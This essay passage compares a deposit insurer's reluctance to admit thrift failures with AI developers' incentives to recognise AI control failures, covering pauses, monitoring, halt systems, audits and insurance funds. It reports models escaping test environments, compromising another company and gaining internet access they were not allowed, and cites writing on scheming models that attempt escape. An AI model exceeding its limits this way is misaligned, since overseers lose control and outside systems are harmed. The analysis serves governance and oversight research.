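The closest thing to a test of whether money would have changed FSLIC's behaviour came in 1988. After Congress had authorized the first new money for FSLIC, it dealt with far more thrifts and recorded far larger losses that year. That fits the argument that a body may not admit failures it cannot pay for, but FSLIC also had a new chairman and paid mostly with promises, so the money may not have caused the change.

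### Why governments with money examine their banks more closely

In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published the results of stress tests, which estimate whether banks could withstand a deep recession. European supervisors ran tests that year too but kept the results secret. They published a second round in 2010, but it was limited, especially in how it treated banks' holdings of government debt. In *Runs versus Lemons*, Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) argue that European governments held back because they had no credible way to pay for what a rigorous test might reveal.

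The model has strong and weak banks that outsiders cannot tell apart, so lenders charge every bank a rate that reflects the average risk. If that rate is too high, strong banks stop borrowing and give up good investments. A government can solve this by revealing which banks are weak, but depositors may then run on those banks and force them to sell assets at a loss.

The government can stop a run by guaranteeing deposits, though it may then have to raise taxes to honour the guarantee. Let ω be the output it saves by protecting one weak bank, ψ the expected cost of that guarantee, and γ a measure of how much harm taxes do. If it protects a share α of all banks, the net gain is

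αω − γ(αψ)²

This is largest when α = ω / (2γψ²). With invented values of 0.2 for ω and 0.5 for ψ, a government with a γ of 1 would protect up to 40 percent of all banks, while one with a γ of 4 would protect only 10 percent.

Suppose a thorough test would expose 30 percent of the banks as weak. The first government can protect all of them, so it loses little by running the test. The second would have to let two-thirds of them collapse, so it may prefer a vaguer test. A bad result on that test would leave depositors unsure enough about whether their bank is weak that they keep their money there.

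Faria-e-Castro and colleagues prove that a government in a stronger financial position never discloses less about its banks than a poorer one, and that it discloses more for some mixtures of strong and weak banks. They also give a numerical example in which the poorer government spends more. It avoids testing its banks because it could not cope with a large run, and then has to guarantee new loans to keep credit flowing. The higher spending result requires a government that dislikes risk and does not know in advance how many banks are weak.

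These results assume that depositors at weak banks can withdraw their money, and that the government can neither stop them nor force banks to raise capital. They also assume that the harm from taxes grows faster than the amount raised. Without the danger of runs, the government would have no reason to withhold information.

The government in this model tries to maximize the country's output, so even public-spirited officials may avoid exposing a failure they cannot pay for. It never hides a result, but it decides beforehand how much to find out, much as FSLIC recorded no estimate for most of its troubled thrifts until 1985.

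The model fits thrifts less well than uninsured banks, because insured depositors had little reason to run when they learned that a thrift was weak. The danger was in revealing that the insurer itself could not pay. The European Central Bank ran a much more rigorous bank review in 2014 than earlier ones, after Europe had created new financial backstops. This timing supports the model, but a handful of tests cannot rule out other explanations, such as supervisors learning from earlier mistakes.

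### When many banks fail at once

A body is most likely to run short of money when many institutions fail at once, and each failure may then also cost more. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows why a regulator that would close failed banks when there are few may rescue some when there are many. The companion paper, *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, explains that this result depends on who can buy the failed banks. Surviving banks can use a failed bank's assets best but have limited cash, while outside buyers have cash but run the assets less well.

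Suppose there are ten banks, each with assets worth $50 million to another bank but only $30 million to an outsider. Each surviving bank has $10 million to spend. If one bank fails, the other nine have $90 million, enough to pay the full $50 million for its assets. If five fail, the survivors have $50 million, enough to buy only one of the five even at the outsiders' price of $30 million. The other four go to outsiders, to whom each is worth $20 million less. A regulator may do less damage by keeping some of the five open.

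Banks can foresee that one that fails alone will be sold, while one that fails with many others may be rescued, so each has a reason to take the same risks as the rest. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that this incentive is stronger for small banks. An insurer that cannot afford many closures could therefore make mass failure more likely.

The first part of the theory fits FSLIC well. The agency's forced mergers had almost stopped by 1986, partly because buyers had become scarce. The second part is less necessary, because regulation and long custom had already given thrifts the same fixed-rate mortgage business without any need to copy one another. The theory also explains only why a regulator would leave failed banks open, and it does not require the regulator to pretend that they are sound.

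### Disliking the remedy and doubting the problem

Officials who avoid admitting a failure may not be lying. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of whether people doubt a problem more when they dislike the proposed remedy. Three were about environmental science and one was about crime.

Republicans read about climate change together with a possible response. According to IFLScience, a popular science site, 22 percent accepted scientists' estimate of future warming when the response involved taxes or government regulation, and 55 percent did when it relied on new technology and the free market. The crime study found a similar effect among liberals who supported gun control, so the tendency was not limited to Republicans. Troy Campbell explained it this way in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014):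 "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

The experiments are useful because survey data leave cause and effect unclear. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that among both Democrats and Republicans, people who believed more strongly in climate change supported climate policies more. They point out that disbelief could be either a cause or a result of opposing a policy.

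There seems to be no published direct replication of Campbell and Kay's studies, and the researchers called for larger samples. The participants were also judging remedies that offended their political values, whereas an insurer's managers face a remedy they cannot afford. The findings are therefore only suggestive about officials, but they leave open the possibility that some members of Congress who dismissed the estimates of FSLIC's losses in 1987 were sincere, even if the cost had influenced what they believed.

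### English schools with weak concrete

In August 2023, days before the start of term, the UK's Department for Education told schools in England to stop using every room known to contain reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC), unless they had already made it safe. Builders had used this light, porous concrete in schools from the 1950s to the mid-1990s. It weakens with age and damp, and can collapse without warning. The argument suggests that a body short of money would avoid giving such an order.

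The department did not have enough money to repair its schools. In 2020 it recommended spending £5.3 billion a year to maintain them and deal with the most serious dangers, but it received an average of £3.1 billion, according to the trade magazine FMJ. A former head of the department said that the Treasury had paid to rebuild about 50 schools a year when officials thought 300 to 400 were necessary (Institute for Government, *School concrete crisis shows the danger of short-term capital budget thinking*).

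Until that summer, the department had told schools to close rooms only where surveyors judged the concrete critical, and to monitor the rest. Officials told the Public Accounts Committee what had changed (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Concrete had failed in a commercial building and in a school outside England. A beam caught it both times, so engineers could examine it, and they concluded that a visual inspection would have rated it non-critical. Then, in late August, concrete that surveyors had rated non-critical failed at a school in England.

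Keegan (2023), the minister responsible, wrote in *Education Secretary* that "we had no choice" because her first duty was to keep pupils and staff safe. But the four premises offer a fuller explanation, because most of them were weak or false in this case.

The first response was cheap compared with the repairs. Schools had to empty some rooms, but most could teach elsewhere. Of the 147 schools on the department's first list, 104 were teaching all their pupils in person, 20 were teaching partly online, 19 had delayed the start of term and four were fully online. The department also had contracts for temporary classrooms because it had expected to find more critical cases. The Education Committee's *Foundations of Learning* (2026) records that the department had spent £211 million on the problem by October 2025, about a tenth of one year's gap between the funding it had wanted for its buildings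 and what it received.

Exposure did the department little extra harm, because it could not go bankrupt and the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, had already reported the shortage of money in June 2023. Schools Week's *700k pupils in schools needing major repair work* noted that the department had rated the risk of a fatal collapse as "critical and very likely" since 2021.

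Waiting was also unlikely to make the problem go away. Old concrete does not recover, and if a ceiling had fallen on a class, people would have asked what ministers knew. Even the usual excuse of needing more evidence would have spared schools little disruption. Surveyors would have had to drill into the panels to tell safe ones from dangerous ones, and schools would have had to empty the rooms first. Officials judged this about as disruptive as making the rooms safe.

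The argument fits what happened next somewhat better. Schools Week's *RAAC* reported that the Chancellor said the government would "spend what it takes", but that hours later the Treasury said the money would have to come from the department's existing budget. The department left most of the cost to the next government spending review. It confirmed RAAC in 234 schools and colleges, and by October 2025 it had removed the concrete from 62. Rebuilding takes years in any case, so lack of money explains only part of the delay. But witnesses told the Education Committee that affected schools were taking places in an existing rebuilding programme that had not grown.

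The department's reasons for not closing all the rooms earlier are less clear. It had known since a school roof collapsed in Kent in 2018 that RAAC could fail suddenly. But it was following structural engineers' guidance, and the failures of 2023 gave it new evidence that the guidance was not safe enough for schools. Reasonable doubt explains the delay at least as well as reluctance to pay. The case shows that a body can recognize a failure before it has the money to repair it, if it can afford the first step.

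### Four remedies and how they can fail

The most direct remedy is to fund the response before anything fails. Another $19 billion would let the hypothetical insurer pay its whole bill today. But a loan it could not repay would only postpone the shortfall.

Officials may still choose not to use the money, as happened at FSLIC in 1983 and 1984. The fund may also be too small even if it looks ample, as FSLIC's reserves had for decades. If banks expect a rescue, they have more reason to take the same risks as one another. *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* proposes helping surviving banks to buy failed ones instead. This avoids the same waste that a rescue does, but it rewards banks for surviving when others fail.

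Another remedy is to make the first response cheaper, as the school closures did. If recognizing failures only required the insurer to stop the failed thrifts from growing and replace their managers, the insurer could afford to recognize every failure, for perhaps $2 billion. *Let the Worst One Fail* suggests a different way to limit the cost when a government cannot credibly threaten to close every weak bank. The government can support the best performers and close or merge the worst, which gives every bank a reason to avoid coming last.

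The cheap response risks becoming the only one. Two years after the closures, some English schools still relied on marquees or modular classrooms. Most thrifts to which FSLIC sent temporary managers also stayed open. Once pupils are back in class or a thrift has new managers, the government is under less pressure to pay for a permanent solution. Another weakness of closing only the worst banks is that banks can hide their losses to avoid ranking last.

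A third approach is to let someone who does not pay for the response decide whether a failure has occurred. GAO's auditors had no fund to protect when they reported FSLIC's deficit, and the engineers who examined the fallen concrete did not have to find money for new schools. But an outsider's finding achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Congress did not cover FSLIC's losses after GAO's 1987 report, and the gap in school funding remained after the National Audit Office's warning.

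Someone who does not have to pay for a failure may also raise too many alarms. About two-thirds of the schools that suspected they had RAAC turned out not to have it. Those false alarms were worth accepting when each led only to a survey, but they would not be if each closed a school or a bank.

Outsiders also depend on information from people who will bear the consequences of reporting it. Essex County Council pressed its schools to answer the government's questionnaire about RAAC. An Essex MP told the Public Accounts Committee that this was partly why so many of the affected schools were in the county, though the age of the buildings also mattered. Another council could have concluded that replying slowly would keep its schools open.

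The last remedy is to penalize concealment. Suppose the insurer's managers value its survival at 100 points and waiting gives it a 30 percent chance of surviving, so waiting is worth 30 points to them. There is a 70 percent chance that the bill rises instead, and then investigators will discover what the managers hid and impose a penalty. A penalty of more than about 43 points therefore makes waiting worse than admitting the failure at the start.

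A penalty for hiding a failure can lead managers who have already hidden one to keep hiding it. If they confess, they will certainly be penalized and the insurer will close, whereas they may escape both by waiting. An amnesty for those who confess would help, but managers who expect one have less reason to be honest at the start.

Officials can also avoid the penalty by not looking for failures. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues note that governments would struggle to conceal stress test results, so the best way to keep that information from the public is not to produce it. Requiring regular tests prevents this only if someone other than those officials decides how thorough the tests must be. Officials who sincerely doubt a failure because they dislike the remedy may not think they are concealing anything, so the threat of a penalty will do little to change their minds.

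## What the case suggests about recognising AI control failures

An AI control failure occurs when a developer can no longer rely on its AI system to stay within the limits set for it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing left their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. But if admitting a failure obliges a developer to stop work it needs to continue, the developer has the same reason to stay silent as an insurer that cannot pay for the failures it admits.

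### Who would admit a failure, and who would pay

| | Failed thrift | AI control failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees it first | The thrift's managers, then examiners | The developer's own staff |
| Who can declare it | The Bank Board or a state regulator | Usually the developer |
| What the response involves | Paying depositors, selling assets | Pausing training, withdrawing the model or retraining it |
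| Who pays for the response | FSLIC, then taxpayers | The developer, its investors and its customers |
| Who pays for delay | FSLIC, then taxpayers | Anyone the model harms |

A developer therefore plays the roles of the thrift, its supervisor and its insurer. It takes the risk, decides whether something has gone wrong, and pays to fix it.

Developers have published little about what that costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research from the stricter security it introduced that summer. OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors, so monitoring $100 million of model use would cost about $20 million. Retraining can also mean abandoning finished work. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that, after an incident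 in September, OpenAI said it would start a new training run instead of resuming the one involved.

The finances of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give an idea of what a longer stop could cost. Its securities filing of November 2, 2026, disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments. An amendment eight days later put them at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months of September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) put the company's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion. If Anthropic withdrew all its models and revenue would otherwise have stayed at that level, the figures would be:

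| | Two weeks | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost, $bn | 2.6 | 68 |
| Commitments falling due anyway, $bn | 2.7 | 71 |

Anthropic could probably get through the two weeks. After a year it would owe $71 billion with almost nothing coming in, unless investors covered the gap or it could resell its computing.

Few control failures would require a developer to withdraw everything, however. A developer that pauses only training keeps its sales, and one that withdraws a single faulty model can offer customers an older one. So a developer could truthfully say that it cannot afford to stop its whole business for long, but it would have much more trouble truthfully saying this about a short pause in training.

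### Unable to stop, or unwilling

A developer that cannot afford to stop would stop if somebody covered its losses, but one with plenty of money may still refuse because a rival would overtake it.

Suppose a three-month pause would cost a developer $3 billion in idle computing and another $10 billion in lost future sales if its rivals carried on. The developer has $20 billion in cash, so it can afford the pause, but it may still refuse if it thinks the pause is worth less than $13 billion to it. More cash would not change that decision, but an agreement with its rivals to pause together might, because it would cut the cost to $3 billion.

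Developers can also make themselves unable to stop. Anthropic chose to sign its computing contracts, and each one makes a long pause harder to afford. FSLIC had much less choice about being short of money, because it depended on Congress for funding.

Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. He described the unwilling kind of developer in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, published in August 2024. He imagined a company whose models do most of its research. Staff catch a model making a serious attempt to escape and rule out innocent explanations, such as a user having told it to. Colleagues who want to carry on can still argue that the model was imitating science fiction, or that one bad episode among millions proves little, and they can point out that competitors are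 only months behind.

Earlier that year, Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* had treated it as plausible that developers would stop using a model after catching it trying to escape, while acknowledging that this might seem an absurdly weak thing to ask. The group later advised planning for developers who would not stop. Its *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers developers who knowingly use scheming models, meaning models that secretly work against them, and adds that such a developer might at least devote far more of its resources to reducing the danger.

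Shlegeris's argument was a forecast based on an imagined case in which lack of cash plays little part. The developer carries on because the evidence is open to dispute and stopping would help its rivals.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In its original safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The company removed that commitment in February 2026.

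Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, it had introduced the earlier safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but later ones might be impossible for one company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

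In other statements, the company put more weight on competition. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

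These reasons combine honest doubt, inability and preference. No company can buy a level of security that does not exist, but a company that fears losing ground to rivals can still stop. The competitive reason is good evidence that the prospect of commercial loss affects what a developer will promise. Mowshowitz describes broader criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and many now expected it to do nothing that would much interfere with its business plans.

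Anthropic announced and explained the change before reaching the higher levels, so Breeden's complaint that the Bank Board concealed its decision to wait would not apply here.

**A report that understated acceleration.** In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

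In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This finding is about capability rather than loss of control, since a model can double the speed of research while staying within every limit its developer sets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals separately with misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. The wording does show that a developer can choose how to describe a result close to its own threshold, much as a thrift's reported capital depended on which accounting rules it used. The wording is not proof of concealment, because the company's central estimate was below two.

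Acceleration also increases the progress a developer loses if it stops using AI models in its research. Suppose its researchers make one unit of progress a month by themselves and two with help from the models. If a control failure forces the developer to withdraw the models for a month, it loses one unit. If the models tripled the pace, it would lose two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

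### Developers did stop in 2026

The events of 2026 fit badly with a simple prediction that developers will hide failures and carry on:

| What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two most advanced models | US government | June 12 to July 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models | OpenAI | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
| OpenAI's largest planned run of that training | OpenAI | Until August 28 |
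| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 |

OpenAI's August pause was its first over safety, according to Fortune (2026). It followed the Hugging Face incident, but also OpenAI's statement on August 7 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its coming model, Astra, which Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing development at that threshold. The pause is therefore some evidence that a promise made in advance can hold when it becomes difficult to keep, but it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a control failure alone.

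The September pause is better evidence on that point because it followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. According to 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI published an account of the incident and said it might have to pause again. It also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

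Anthropic also disclosed failures that it might have been able to hide. The same Beijing newspaper reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 security test runs and announced three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems. Two affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. The company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training it considered non-essential. In August, however, it told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

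In its amended filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. An organisation determined to avoid bad news would have waited for those observations. But METR had published its assessment five days earlier, and Anthropic's policy no longer obliged it to pause. Removing that obligation may have made the admission easier, but it also made the admission less useful for predicting what Anthropic would do next.

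The government's order in June worked differently from all of these. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw the two models. Anthropic survived 19 days without its best products, but that doesn't show it would have withdrawn them by choice. The order also shows that a government can stop a model without an insurance fund. FSLIC could not close a thrift without finding money for the depositors, whereas most of the loss from withdrawing an AI model falls on the developer and its customers.

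### Whether short pauses predict long ones

OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks or less for most of the work they covered, and they did not interrupt its main business. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use its models kept running through the September pause. The company was short of computing power that month, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If the pause freed some chips for paying customers, OpenAI gave up less by pausing than it would have in a quieter month.

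The harm a pause does to a developer can also grow faster than the pause's length. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival loses a sixth of its lead if it pauses for two weeks, but ends up three months behind if it pauses for six months. Customers, employees and investors who would tolerate the short pause might leave during the long one. Similarly, FSLIC could pay for the few dozen failures it dealt with in 1983, but not for closing every insolvent thrift.

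A developer that did not know how to correct its model would need a long pause. OpenAI thought it had made good progress by September 1. *Path to Astra* (2026) described a test in which models were given very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. An earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was safe enough to release. Less than three weeks later, another model exceeded its limits during research. OpenAI may have been right about Astra, but its improvements had not made the next research model reliable. A developer that repeatedly faced such setbacks would have to choose between pausing indefinitely and continuing with a model it did not trust.

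The short pauses are good evidence that a leading developer will give up a few weeks of progress after a limited failure. OpenAI chose to pause again after already losing progress to one pause, and each gave its staff practice in stopping. But the pauses are much weaker evidence about what a developer would do in Shlegeris's example, where the models do most of the company's research and it could lose its place in the market by stopping them.

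### Halt systems, auditors and shared limits

The remedies for an insurer that hides failures were to make the first response easy to take, let an outsider decide, penalize concealment and provide money in advance. By December 2026, AI developers and governments had tried or proposed versions of each.

OpenAI has done the most to limit how much the first response disrupts work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output in research within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down. Staff can halt one job, investigate and restart it, so a false alarm sets them back perhaps an hour, which makes it easier to act on a mere suspicion. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff should also pause a job if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The 1991 banking law similarly required officials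 to justify delay.

A halt system works only if it is reliable and somebody uses it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the stop control failed during the September incident. Stopping a job quickly also does not correct the model, just as sending new managers into a thrift did not make it solvent.

OpenAI has also begun to develop safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. A developer could then no longer continue just because nobody had proved that something was wrong. OpenAI admits that its documents are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. If developers judge their own safety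 cases, one under pressure can accept a weak argument.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

METR's work for Anthropic shows why the terms of these audits matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. For the later assessment of acceleration, METR received much more data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other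 developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern, but readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

GAO worked for Congress and could report FSLIC's deficit without the Bank Board's approval. An auditor that an AI developer chooses and pays has more reason to avoid an unwelcome finding. Even an independent auditor cannot make the developer stop, and the AI accord is voluntary.

A company that sells shares can face penalties for misleading investors, which gives Anthropic a reason to be candid in its filings. But securities law is a poor tool for this purpose because, as The State of AI points out, its disclosure rules are based on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial. A control failure might do great harm to the public without much affecting the share price, especially if nobody could trace the harm to the model.

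At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The company argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and said its own pause had hurt it competitively, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A shared limit would reduce the part of a pause's cost that money cannot cover. In the earlier example, it would cut the cost of a three-month pause from $13 billion to $3 billion.

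The proposal leaves open where the limits would be and how a developer would pass them. Each company would also want its rivals to obey the limits but would find reasons why its own model had not reached them. OpenAI appears to accept that companies cannot manage this alone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to change developers' incentives and help monitor what they do.

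Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposed that governments insure developers against catastrophes and charge fees that rise with the risk. That would reward caution, but it would not pay a developer for stopping. Developers could instead pay into a shared insurance fund that compensates any member for pausing after a control failure. If five developers each paid in $1 billion a year, the fund would hold $15 billion after three years, enough for two pauses that cost $6 billion each.

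Such a fund would repeat FSLIC's mistake if it assumed that failures were rare and unconnected. Developers use similar methods, so their models may fail in similar ways at about the same time. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes recent security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If all five members had to pause together, the fund would need $30 billion but have only $15 billion. FSLIC's members had strong reasons to hide their failures, but a struggling developer might exaggerate one to get money from the fund.

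### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference from FSLIC is that nobody owes a fixed sum when an AI control failure occurs. FSLIC had guaranteed deposits of up to $100,000 an account, so an auditor could compare what it owed with what it held. An AI developer can respond to the same incident by pausing for a day or a year, and the cost depends on which it chooses. A developer's claim that it cannot afford to respond is therefore harder to check. It could mean that the company would go bankrupt, or only that it would lose its lead.

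Evidence of an AI control failure is also easier to dispute than evidence of a thrift's insolvency. People argued about the value of thrifts' loans, but by 1987 every serious estimate showed that hundreds of thrifts were insolvent. An AI model has no balance sheet, so when it breaks a rule, its developer has to judge whether the cause is a badly designed test, a flaw that retraining can remove or a general tendency that will return in another form. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR found that much of the evidence on acceleration had more than one plausible interpretation. Reasonable doubt therefore explains more of a developer's hesitation than it did of FSLIC's in 1987, but it also gives a better excuse to a developer that simply prefers to carry on.

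Finally, FSLIC could put off its losses because taxpayers were able to pay them later. Taxpayers eventually paid most of the clean-up cost of about $160 billion. For a small AI failure, courts or governments could make the developer compensate its victims. But no developer can pay for more harm than it is worth, so it can have the same reason to gamble as the owners of an insolvent thrift. Suppose carrying on would earn a developer $5 billion, with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so stopping is better for society as a whole. But if the developer is worth $200 billion, its own expected loss is only $2 billion, and it gains by carrying on.

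In a severe enough loss of control, governments and taxpayers might be unable to pay either, and no sum would undo the harm. A developer's managers might be among the victims, which gives them a reason for caution that thrift owners lacked. How much this restrains them depends on how likely they think such a disaster is.
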